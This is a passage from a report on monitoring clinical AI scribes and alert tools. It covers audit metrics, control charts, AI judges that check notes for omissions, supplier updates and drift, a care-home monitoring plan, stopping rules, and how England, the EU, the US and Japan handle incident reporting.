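| Accuracy | Share of sampled drafts and signed notes with an important error | Auditors may become stricter or more lenient |
| Edits | How much staff change, and whether the changes concern medicines, diagnoses or style | Edits also fall when staff stop checking |
| Overrides | Share of alerts or suggestions that staff reject, and why | Staff may reject good advice |
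| Use | Share of visits with the tool, and drafts that staff abandon | Staff may avoid it with the hardest patients, which makes it look more accurate |
| Workload | Time in notes, time spent checking and after-hours work | Signing drafts unread saves time |
| Incidents | Errors, near misses and complaints | Reports rise when staff become more willing to report |
| Patient outcomes | Falls, harm from medicines and unplanned admissions | They have many other causes |

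Patient outcomes matter most but are the hardest to interpret in one organisation. Suppose a practice's patients over 75 have 20 unplanned admissions in a typical month. The count could reach 33 by chance alone, so even a 50% increase might not stand out.

The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American membership body, gives formulas and reference values for scribes. It rightly advises organisations to adjust the values to their own baseline. For example, it suggests comparing the share of notes that contain a clinically significant error with a published figure of 26.3%, but that figure is the average error rate for key elements within notes. If a scribe got 26.3% of key elements wrong at random, about 95% of notes with ten such elements would contain at least one error.

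CHAI also sets a target of zero known clinically significant errors in signed notes. An organisation can meet that target by never looking for errors, so it should report how many notes it checked.

The owner should label each audited note with the patient's age group, frailty, language and any dementia, along with the setting and whether an interpreter or relative was present. For speech recognition, CHAI suggests acting when the word error rates of two groups differ by more than 10 percentage points. If the software gets 8% of words wrong for most patients but 19% for people over 85, the organisation would have the supplier correct the problem and then retest the software before continuing to use it.

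### Why fewer edits can be a bad sign

Some suppliers report how much of each draft clinicians keep. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the supplier used this formula:

share kept = 1 − (words added, replaced or deleted) / (words in the final note)

Because of technical problems, it could supply the figure for only 960 of 7,545 individual notes, so a buyer should check before launch that the data will be available.

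The formula gives every word the same weight. If the GP corrects a dangerous mistake by changing "40 milligrams" to "80 milligrams" in a 300-word note, the share kept is still 99.7%. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes the related point that scores for whole notes don't show what content changed.

A draft that nobody edits may be correct, or it may contain errors that nobody noticed. Harvey and colleagues report that clinicians in the Hawaii pilot said 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing. The table uses invented figures to show how the number of corrections could halve for two different reasons.

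| Per 100 notes | First month | Later, with better drafts | Later, with weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Faulty drafts that the clinician corrects | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Faulty notes after signing | 12 | 6 | 21 |

Only an audit of both the original drafts and the signed notes can show whether the drafts have improved or checking has weakened, so the organisation has to keep a sample of the drafts alongside the notes. Staff can carry on as they are if the drafts have improved, but if checking has weakened, managers should look at workload before blaming individuals.

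### Sampling notes

Each month the owner should draw a random sample of notes from the whole organisation. Individual clinicians can also check their own notes. Ekstrom suggests they write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before looking at the AI's draft. For Mrs Pryce's GP, that would be one note a day.

Ekstrom also recommends extra checks after first consultations, serious diagnoses and conversations involving relatives. The organisation should record the results of these checks separately, because adding difficult visits to the random sample would make the scribe appear to be getting worse.

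### Using a control chart

A control chart shows whether a month's error rate is outside the range that chance would normally produce. If *p* is the baseline rate and *n* the number of notes audited each month, the usual limits are

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard deviation, often written as the Greek letter sigma, which is why these are called three-sigma limits. With a 30% baseline and 100 notes a month, the limits are about 16% and 44%. A scribe whose performance is stable would produce a result outside them about once in 370 months.

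The limits that keep false alarms so rare also mean that the chart often misses real changes. If the true error rate rises from 30% to 40%, the same approximation gives only about a 22% chance that the audit result exceeds the upper limit in any one month, and about a 47% chance that the chart has still given no signal after three months.

With 400 notes a month, the upper limit falls to about 37%, and the chance of detecting the rise in any one month is about 90%. But at 20 minutes a note, the audit would take 133 hours a month instead of 33.

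A practice that can check only 100 notes a month could add a warning line at two standard deviations, or about 39%. This line would detect the same rise in more than half of months and give a false warning of a rise about once in four years. When the rate crosses the line, the owner could start investigating without yet restricting the tool.

The baseline should stay fixed until the owner has a reason to change it. If the practice recalculates it every month from recent results, a scribe that gets slightly worse each month may never cross the upper limit. A result below the lower limit is also worth investigating, because the auditors may have become more lenient.

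Small groups need separate samples. If 25 of the 100 notes are about people with dementia, the upper limit for that group is about 57%, so their error rate could almost double without triggering a signal. Combining three months of notes lowers the limit to about 46%, and auditing more of the group's notes lowers it further. But charting every possible group would produce too many false alarms. With ten independent charts, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is more than one in four.

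*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also treats detecting a decline in performance as a series of statistical tests. It identifies two unsolved problems: how to monitor a tool when few of its outputs have been checked, and how to find which groups a decline affects.

Serious errors should be reviewed without waiting for a monitoring chart to show a problem. CHAI recommends a safety review whenever a signed note contains an error that could cause moderate or severe harm.

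### Using AI to check more notes

AI checkers, which researchers call judges, could make it affordable to check every note, but they are weak at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues measured this weakness in their August 2026 paper.

The team first considered using public collections of consultations as the answer key, since these include notes written by clinicians. But all 98 usable notes differed from their transcripts in at least one important way. The team therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and made 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact, and in the other 202, one note had an added or altered fact.

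In practice, a judge has only one version of a note to assess. When given single notes, the eight basic designs missed 58% to 99% of those with an omission. The designs that missed the fewest also flagged about 32% of complete notes, so their performance was close to chance.

Among the other judges tested, Composo's own caught 16.4% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 12.1% of the complete ones, a result the company had little commercial reason to publish.

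Results improved when the AI checked facts one by one. The paper compares two ways of doing this.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Cost per note | What the flag tells the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | Which fact is missing and how much it matters |
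| One prompt that lists and checks the facts, with more computing time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | Only that the note scored below 10 out of 10 |

The two methods flagged 39.7% and 58.9% of notes with omissions graded critical. Giving a judge the list of facts without requiring a verdict on each accounted for only about a third of the improvement. But the separate-step method was much worse at detecting added or altered content, so an organisation using it would need another check for such errors.

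Both methods still failed to flag most notes in which a fact was missing from one place but appeared elsewhere. Of the 57 such notes, the first method flagged none and the second flagged four.

The settings also didn't transfer to notes from commercial scribes. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of notes in which the earlier audit had not confirmed any error. Some of those flags were probably right, since that audit used a strict standard. After Fox and colleagues reset the threshold, these rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. Each organisation would have to set its own threshold using notes that people have checked.

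A judge this weak can still help detect a trend. Suppose 15% of a practice's notes have an omission, and the judge flags 36.9% of those and 6.2% of the others. It will flag about 11% of all notes. If omissions double to 30%, it will flag about 15%. With 2,000 notes a month, the upper control limit is about 13%, so the practice would almost certainly notice the increase. The AI charges would be about $92 a month. The practice would still have to audit notes by hand to find out what had changed, and it should keep using the same version of the judge.

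### Investigating a change

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because the patients, the working practice or the software has changed. A surgery might take on a care home's residents, its doctors might start leaving their phones in their pockets during visits, or the supplier might replace the language model. Each cause needs a different remedy; for example, retraining the doctors won't fix a faulty update.

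The owner should first check whether the auditors have changed how they judge errors, by having them mark some old notes again, and then compare errors by date, staff member, patient group, setting and software version. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists confusing screen design, heavy workloads and poor training as other possible causes. It recommends weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents, sudden changes and software updates.

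An update can greatly change a tool's performance. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical. They scored each version's notes against criteria that clinicians had written for 823 cases. The median score stayed at about 84% across the first four versions, despite changes to the instructions and the structure of the output. It rose to about 95% in the fifth, when the team switched to newer language models.

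That update was an improvement, but it shows how much a product can change while keeping the same name and screen. In a later version, the team gave simpler tasks to smaller models to save money, which cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30% without a measurable loss of quality. A clinic using the scribe could not notice such a change unless the supplier told it.

If a supplier updates a scribe without notice halfway through the month and the error rate rises from 30% to 50%, the monthly audit will average about 40%, which is below the 44% limit. If each note carries a version number, the owner can compare error rates before and after the update and detect the rise.

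The contract should require the supplier to provide:

- the version of the speech recogniser, language model, instructions and safety settings used for each note
- written notice before any of these change, with the reason
- error rates for the old and new versions on the same recordings, broken down by age and language
- a way to delay an update or return to the previous version

CHAI likewise recommends keeping the model version and safety settings for each encounter, so that people can later reconstruct what happened.

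The organisation also needs its own test. It could keep about 50 recordings of consultations, either real ones recorded with consent or ones played by actors, and run them through every new version before staff use it. The recordings should include quiet voices, relatives who interrupt, and long lists of medicines. Since a language model can write different notes from the same recording, the owner should run each one more than once before concluding that a difference comes from the update.

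### Monitoring alerts that prevent what they predict

An alert that prevents a fall can look like a false one, so a care home could hide some alerts at random and record what happens. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 135 residents, 40 of whom would have fallen without help. If the home hid the alerts for one in five of the flagged residents, staff would see alerts for 108 residents and not for the other 27.

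| Falls among residents with hidden alerts | Falls among residents with visible alerts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | The predictions are accurate and staff are preventing falls |
| 30% | 30% | The predictions are accurate but the response isn't working |
| 15% | 15% | The predictions have become less accurate, and the response isn't working |

Results for 27 people could be wrong by about 17 percentage points either way, so the home would need to combine results from many months or work with other homes. It should hold back alerts only with ethical approval and while it is unsure whether they help. It should never hold back alerts about immediate danger.

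If hiding alerts would be unacceptable, the nurse can record what she finds when she responds to an alert, before any treatment changes the outcome. For a falls alert, she might note whether the resident's blood pressure drops on standing. Staff should make the same check on a few randomly chosen residents without alerts, to find risks that the tool misses. The organisation should also track injuries among all its residents.

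Overrides need a similar check. At Penda, managers could see the input to AI Consult, its advice and the clinician's final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. Korom and colleagues report that when clinicians ignored many red alerts, managers reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound before increasing the coaching. If most of the alerts had been wrong, the same override rate would have been a reason to change the software.

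### What monitoring costs

People's time is likely to cost more than the computing. Shah and colleagues spent about $25,000 on computing for Hyperscribe, or roughly $3,600 for each version tested. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours reviewing cases and writing the scoring criteria. Their time comes to about $92,000 at the $100 an hour implied by the paper's figures. The team can reuse the criteria, so testing another version should be much cheaper.

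The team also analysed 107 comments from clinicians using the scribe over three months. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December. One clinician complained that the scribe recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The developers then made the instructions clearer about who was speaking and changed the speech recogniser. Such complaints became much rarer.

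Four of the nine authors work for Canvas Medical. Clinicians chose whether to comment, so fewer complaints could mean that the scribe made fewer errors or that users stopped reporting faults they had grown used to. The comments were useful for identifying what to fix, but they can't measure how often the scribe made errors.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin published their monitoring procedures in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). According to Shah and colleagues, the procedures covered 20 practitioners and more than 8,500 encounters. CHAI reports that the university's later trial detected no drift in performance over 24 weeks. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one product and does not guarantee that performance will remain stable after the next update.

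Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of monitoring are a problem for health systems with limited resources. A care home has far fewer resources than Stanford, so it needs a much smaller monitoring plan.

### A plan for a care home

This example uses a hypothetical care home with 40 residents, whose staff write about 3,600 notes a month. The deputy manager is responsible for the AI scribe, and a senior care worker takes over when she is away. The times are rough estimates.

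| When | What the home does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Checks 40 existing notes, then tests the scribe with staff and willing residents, including people whose speech is hard to follow | One day |
| Every week | Picks ten AI-drafted notes at random and compares each with the recording, or with what the care worker remembers | One hour |
| Every month | Counts errors for residents with and without dementia, and asks staff and two families what they have noticed | One hour |
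| After a fall, a hospital stay or a change of medicine | Checks that day's notes for the facts the next shift needs | Ten minutes |
| After a software update | Runs the same five acted recordings through the new version | One hour |

For the weekly check, the deputy manager should speak to the care worker on the day of the visit, before either of them reads the note, and ask what happened.

Forty notes a month are too few for a useful control chart. If the home's baseline error rate were 30%, the upper limit would be about 52%. Ten homes using the same product could combine their results to get 400 notes a month, which would lower the limit to about 37%. The combined chart could still miss a problem in one home. If that home's error rate rose to 60% while the other nine stayed at 30%, the overall rate would be 33%, still below the limit. Each home therefore has to look at its own errors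 as well.

Ekstrom doesn't expect small practices to produce statistically meaningful results by themselves, and proposes that they send anonymised notes to a shared group of trained reviewers. The same arrangement would suit care homes.

### When to switch a tool off

The organisation should write its stopping rules before launch, while nobody depends on the tool. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends pausing the tool, then recalibrating it and, if that fails, retiring it. Some problems need only a correction or a restriction. The triggers below are suggestions, not tested standards.

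| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A template or setting causes a minor recurring error | Correct it and check the next 50 notes |
| Errors are concentrated in one group, such as people with impaired speech | Stop using the tool for that group until a new test shows that it works for them |
| The error rate exceeds the upper control limit | Pause wider rollout, investigate within a week, and stop use if the cause remains unknown |
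| A draft enters the wrong person's record, or two signed notes contain the same potentially serious error | Stop use everywhere until the cause is known and corrected |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the old version or stop use until the new one passes the organisation's test |
| Nobody has audited the tool for two months | Stop use until somebody does |
| After six months, the tool saves no time and improves neither the notes nor care | Retire it |

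The tool's owner and whoever is in charge at night should both be able to stop it without waiting for a committee. Staff also need to have practised working without it. A care worker can go back to writing notes by hand, but if nurses have replaced their own falls checks with an alert, switching off the alert without restarting those checks could leave residents less safe than they were before the home bought it.

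After a practice stops using a scribe, it still has to correct any errors in the notes already written. If the practice discovers that an update has been turning "might stop spironolactone" into "spironolactone stopped", it has to find every note from that version that mentions a change of medicine. Staff must correct the notes, tell anyone who received them, and check what patients like Mrs Pryce are actually taking. The practice should also notify the supplier, because other surgeries may be using the same version.

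## Organising monitoring across a health system

A rare error may look like a one-off to the practice that finds it. If an update made an AI scribe record a serious allergy wrongly in one note in 5,000, a practice that writes 2,000 notes a month would have about one such error every two and a half months. Two hundred practices of that size using the same product would have about 80 a month, and anyone able to see them all would soon recognise a pattern.

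At present nobody is well placed to monitor these tools across a whole health system. A supplier may have access to drafts and edits from all its customers, but it seldom learns what happened to the patients. Hospital staff know what happened to their own patients but not to patients at other hospitals. Regulators cover the whole country, but they know mainly what people report to them.

### One wrong allergy

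Suppose Mrs Pryce is in hospital, and a doctor using a plain AI scribe asks about allergies. Her daughter says, "Penicillin brings me out in a rash." The scribe attributes the remark to Mrs Pryce, and the doctor signs a note that lists a penicillin allergy. Another program drafts the discharge letter from the hospital record and repeats the error. Mrs Pryce moves to a care home to recover, and a care worker copies the allergy into her file.

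Three weeks later she has a chest infection. Her GP avoids penicillin and prescribes a different antibiotic, but she gets worse and returns to hospital, where a pharmacist talks to the daughter and discovers the mistake.

| Route | What could arrive by it | Where the error is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own data | The draft and the doctor's edits | The doctor left the allergy in, so the draft looks accurate |
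| Hospital incident report | The pharmacist's account of a wrong allergy | The signed note doesn't show that software drafted it, so the report describes a doctor's mistake |
| Care home's report to the Care Quality Commission | Deaths, serious injuries and certain other events | A chest infection wouldn't normally count, and the home believes the allergy is real |
| Report to the MHRA | Problems with medical devices | Nobody knows that a scribe was involved, and a plain scribe isn't a device |
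| Family's complaint | The daughter's account of the conversation | She doesn't know that software wrote the note |

The program that drafted the discharge letter probably isn't a device either, because the MHRA treats putting information from the record into a letter as administrative if a clinician reviews it. Nobody can be sure that penicillin would have kept Mrs Pryce out of hospital, so staff might not record the episode as harm.

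Patients and relatives are poorly placed to make up for gaps in monitoring. In a poll covered in Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*, 89% of people weren't aware whether an NHS appointment in the past year had involved a scribe. Many of them had probably never had an appointment that used one, but those who had could hardly report its mistakes.

A label on the allergy entry would help more than another reporting form. If the label showed the product, version and date, and stayed with the entry whenever someone copied it, the pharmacist could report the error to the supplier. The supplier could then look for other notes that recorded a relative's allergy as the patient's. The pharmacist would still have to contact the care home and the GP.

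### What England asks of suppliers

Suppliers of digital products to the NHS complete an assessment covering clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability, according to NHS England's *Digital technology assessment criteria (DTAC)*. To join the national registry, scribe suppliers must also provide evidence of benefit in real NHS use, describe how they monitor performance and add safeguards against misuse. NHS England checks that the paperwork is complete but does not check whether the monitoring works.

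Until this summer, suppliers also had to register their products as class I medical devices. NHS England (2025) set this requirement in its notice to suppliers, which still included it in February 2026. The RCP points out that the MHRA's July guidance on plain scribes departed from this requirement.

Dropping the condition weakens monitoring. Post-market surveillance is a manufacturer's legal duty to collect and act on evidence about a product after sale, and it applies even to the lowest class of device. NHS England says that device manufacturers must investigate problems, take corrective action and send the MHRA trend and summary reports. They must also report serious incidents, including events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. A supplier whose scribe isn't a device has none of these duties by law, although a hospital can write similar ones into the contract.

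NHS England only encourages organisations that use a device to report safety concerns to the manufacturer and through Yellow Card, the MHRA's scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that many clinicians don't know the scheme covers AI devices. For a plain scribe, the NHS's national database of patient safety events is more suitable because it accepts reports of incidents and near misses whether or not a device was involved. But a report there helps to identify a faulty product only if it names the software.

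Buyers may struggle to find out which rules apply to a product. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, examined 121 scribes on the market and found that 51 required direct contact with the vendor or a demonstration, and only 46 were clearly available in the UK or to the NHS. It concludes that clinicians may be unable to verify which tools are registered devices or meet NHS safety standards. The data predate the registry, which should have made some of this easier.

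The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme that works with a few developers to test how device rules should apply to AI. Patient Safety Learning lists the Airlock among the sources of evidence for the government's recent review of regulation. The MHRA can use the programme to find rules that don't suit AI before changing them for everyone. But the programme covers only a handful of products whose developers chose to take part, so the MHRA can't use it to learn how hundreds of surgeries are using their AI products.

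National policy is pushing adoption ahead of measurement. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* directs NHS organisations to deploy scribes "at pace". In May 2026 the same page still listed guidance on evaluation and monitoring among the documents due in 2026 and 2027. In July, NHS England promised a centre of excellence, run with trusts that already use scribes successfully, to collect evidence and spread what works. The centre would learn more if it also included trusts that had stopped using scribes.

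### What a regional pilot found

Researchers who talk to users can find problems that never become incident reports. In their evaluation of the Midlands pilot, Cresswell and colleagues interviewed 45 people, including clinicians, medical secretaries, managers and suppliers, between January and October 2025. They also spent 16 hours watching consultations in two general practices and two hospital clinics. The pilot tested a scribe built into the electronic record, but some participants used a stand-alone app instead of it or alongside it.

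Many clinicians spent a lot of time between consultations correcting the summaries. They removed irrelevant detail, reorganised the text and added what was missing, including medicine doses and important parts of the history. This work offset the time the scribe was meant to save. One GP needed five minutes to read the scribe's summary of the last consultation, compared with 20 seconds for their own brief notes.

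The missing doses are the most worrying finding for patients like Mrs Pryce. A clinician who restores a dose before signing has prevented harm and has little reason to report the omission, so it could happen every day in every surgery without appearing in a national database.

Some faults were slow to fix. Clinicians wanted to adjust the instructions for what the software put in a letter, but in the integrated system the supplier had to validate and test each change. This protects patients from untested instructions, but staff must correct the same fault by hand while they wait. Some primary care staff stopped using the system.

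None of the participants supported a full rollout of the integrated scribe at that stage, though most thought it had potential. People who had already used the stand-alone app generally preferred it. Cresswell and colleagues nevertheless expect integration to be safer and more efficient in the long run, which is reasonable, but the pilot was too short to confirm it. NHS England now tells organisations to buy products that connect to their record systems.

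The researchers followed up with users about a month after the scribe was introduced, so they may have found early problems that later disappeared. But the participants described themselves as confident with technology and open to AI, and a wider group of staff might have had more difficulty.

The evaluation describes a crowded market in which some vendors let clinicians use their products for free in the hope of winning contracts later. One interviewee compared keeping track of new products to a game of Whack-A-Mole. The number of products makes regional monitoring harder, because ten surgeries using ten different scribes can't combine their error counts to detect a fault in any one scribe.

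### Where the call for national oversight came from

Yesil Science's blog post *Why NHS AI Scribes Need National Oversight* (September 6, 2026) said that a public dialogue report was "now calling for national oversight", and presented the call as a reaction to the MHRA's decision that plain scribes aren't medical devices.

The dialogue's participants couldn't have been reacting to the MHRA's decision, because the dialogue took place in March and the MHRA didn't announce the decision until it published its guidance on July 29. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026) had already covered the dialogue report on June 3.

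Forty-one people took part, first online and then at a one-day workshop. They wanted national bodies to check data security, staff training and the accuracy of notes, and many asked for regular audits and spot checks. They accepted the notes would contain some errors, but thought the NHS, rather than the suppliers, should be accountable for them. They also wanted patients to know when a scribe was in use and to be able to opt out.

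Newton's Tree, a healthcare AI company, commissioned the dialogue. Its chief executive says elsewhere that the company monitors AI in the NHS every day, so it could gain from a requirement for more monitoring. That is no reason to dismiss the participants' views, but most of them knew little about scribes beforehand. The dialogue is therefore evidence of what people expect from the NHS, not of how often the software fails.

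### What the National Commission recommended

Four days after the blog post, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) reported on an unrelated and much larger review. The MHRA had set up the commission a year earlier to advise the government independently. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

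Part of that evidence came from a public call that drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents thought the current rules were not enough to ensure safety and performance. People with complaints are probably more likely to answer such a call, so the figure doesn't represent clinicians or patients in general.

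The Commission wants continuous monitoring of AI medical devices throughout their use. New models would begin under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once they had proved safe in practice. The public would be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that manufacturers would report more regularly on performance and could be fined for breaking the rules. The Commission also recommends improving Yellow Card and thinks some devices now registered on the supplier's word alone may need more scrutiny before use. Contracts would divide responsibilities between supplier and provider so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

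According to its minutes, the National AI Commission also discussed how to give feedback to people who report incidents. This could matter as much as a better reporting form, because a nurse who reports a faulty alert and never hears back has less reason to report the next one.

The government has yet to respond to these recommendations. Those on continuous monitoring also concern medical devices, so monitoring could still miss Mrs Pryce's false allergy. The Commission does recommend updating the definition of a device and making the use of AI in care more transparent. Whether these changes would help her depends on how the government redefines a device, and on whether transparency includes labelling the use of AI in her record as well as displaying a notice in the waiting room.

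Jennifer Dixon is chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission. She says the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

### The European Union

EU device law also places most of the responsibility on manufacturers. They have to collect evidence about how a device performs after sale and use that evidence to update their risk assessments, instructions and design. When they learn of a serious incident, they normally have up to 15 days to tell the authorities, or 10 if someone has died. A near miss can count as a serious incident if it might have caused serious harm. France and Germany also require professional users to report.

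The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems once its rules for them take effect. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from the organisations that use it. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI. That would be useful in a case like Mrs Pryce's, where one program repeated another's mistake, but tools that only draft notes and letters probably won't be high-risk.

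Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For AI medical devices, providers report only the rights breaches under Article 73, because device law already covers harm to health.

Article 73 will therefore matter most for software outside device law. If a local authority used a high-risk system to help decide who receives home care, and the system unlawfully discriminated against people with dementia, the provider would have to report it. If the local authority noticed first, it would have to inform the provider and the regulator. But the article covers only incidents that have led to one of the harms it lists. If an official spotted the problem before it affected anyone, the provider wouldn't have to report it, even though other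 AI providers could have learned from it.

### The United States

American law requires manufacturers and some care providers, but not doctors' offices, to report problems with medical devices. A manufacturer usually has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. Hospitals, nursing homes and home health agencies have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer.

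The FDA publishes these reports in MAUDE, a public database searchable by product. The FDA warns against using the counts to calculate how often a device fails, because many problems go unreported and the database doesn't show how often people used each device.

Reports of single events are also better at revealing a broken pump than a model that is slowly getting worse. If the sensitivity of a falls score drops from 80% to 65%, no single missed fall proves that anything has changed, because the score always missed some. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how organisations should measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect drift, but the request created no new duties.

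In the same month, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals and other care organisations, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance is voluntary, but it can cover plain scribes because it isn't limited to medical devices. It asks organisations to monitor their tools and to share reports of AI-related safety events confidentially, for example through patient safety organisations, which analyse incidents from many providers. Confidentiality should make hospitals more willing to admit mistakes, but it may also prevent buyers from finding out which product was involved.

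### Comparing the systems

Japan, which has the oldest population of any large country, requires hospitals, clinics and health professionals under its device law to report a device problem when they judge it necessary to prevent harm. England doesn't place this legal duty on clinicians. Care providers in Japan must also report accidents to the municipality, whatever the cause.

| | England | EU | United States | Japan |
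|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report device problems | Manufacturers | Manufacturers, and professional users in some countries | Manufacturers, hospitals, nursing homes and home health agencies | Manufacturers, hospitals, clinics and health professionals |
| What triggers a report | Actual or possible death or serious harm to health | The same under device law; actual harm or a rights breach under the AI Act | Death, serious injury, or (for manufacturers) a malfunction likely to cause either | Serious harm, or a malfunction that could cause it |
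| Tools outside device law | NHS incident database | AI Act, if high-risk | Voluntary confidential reporting | Probably no AI-specific duty |
| Social care | Care homes report deaths and serious injuries, but needn't identify software | Varies by country; the AI Act will cover some decisions about support | Nursing homes and home health agencies, for devices | Accidents go to the municipality |
| Published results | Safety alerts; the Commission wants a public search for AI devices | Mainly safety notices | Individual device reports | Lists of device reports |

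The American rules would do the most to bring a nursing home into device reporting. The NHS database is the most natural place to report a problem with a plain scribe. None of the four systems would reliably detect the false allergy, because each depends on someone discovering that software caused the error.

### Why few reports don't mean few errors

An error has to get through several stages before it becomes a report:

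reports = errors × share discovered × share traced to the tool × share reported

Suppose AI scribes cause 1,000 serious errors in a year. Staff discover 20% of them, trace 10% of those to the software and report 25% of the traced errors, so the regulator receives five reports. If the NHS then labels AI-written entries and staff trace twice as many errors to the software, the regulator receives ten reports, although the scribes make no more errors than before. A supplier that makes reporting easy can therefore look more dangerous than one that makes it difficult.

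The number of reports also depends on how many notes a product generates. Ten reports from a million notes is a quarter of the rate of four reports from 100,000, so a popular product can have the most reports and the lowest rate. Regulators could not calculate even this rate unless suppliers disclosed how many notes each version produced.

Much of what the public knows about scribe errors has come from outside the official routes. Patients told local branches of the watchdog Healthwatch about mistakes in their records, which led it to commission a poll of 4,039 adults (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports errors that had got past a clinician's check. In an example from Yesil Science, a scribe turned "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves,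 into active nerve damage.

Social workers told interviewers about the false entry on suicidal thoughts, and researchers found the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model by testing it on patients' records. Neither account shows how common scribe errors are. Healthwatch quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health research body, as saying that the NHS has "very little understanding of the outcomes" of scribes.

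Random audits across many organisations could measure the common errors. If 50 organisations each checked 20 notes a month by the same rules, their 1,000 monthly notes could estimate a 30% error rate to within about 3 percentage points at best. If those notes were divided equally among 19 suppliers, each supplier would have about 53, and the margin would be 12 points. A national programme would therefore have to concentrate on a few products at a time or check many more notes.

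Audits can't replace incident reports. An audit of 1,000 notes has about an 82% chance of missing an allergy error that occurs in one note in 5,000. A pharmacist who asks the right question and knows which software wrote the note could find the error before an audit does.
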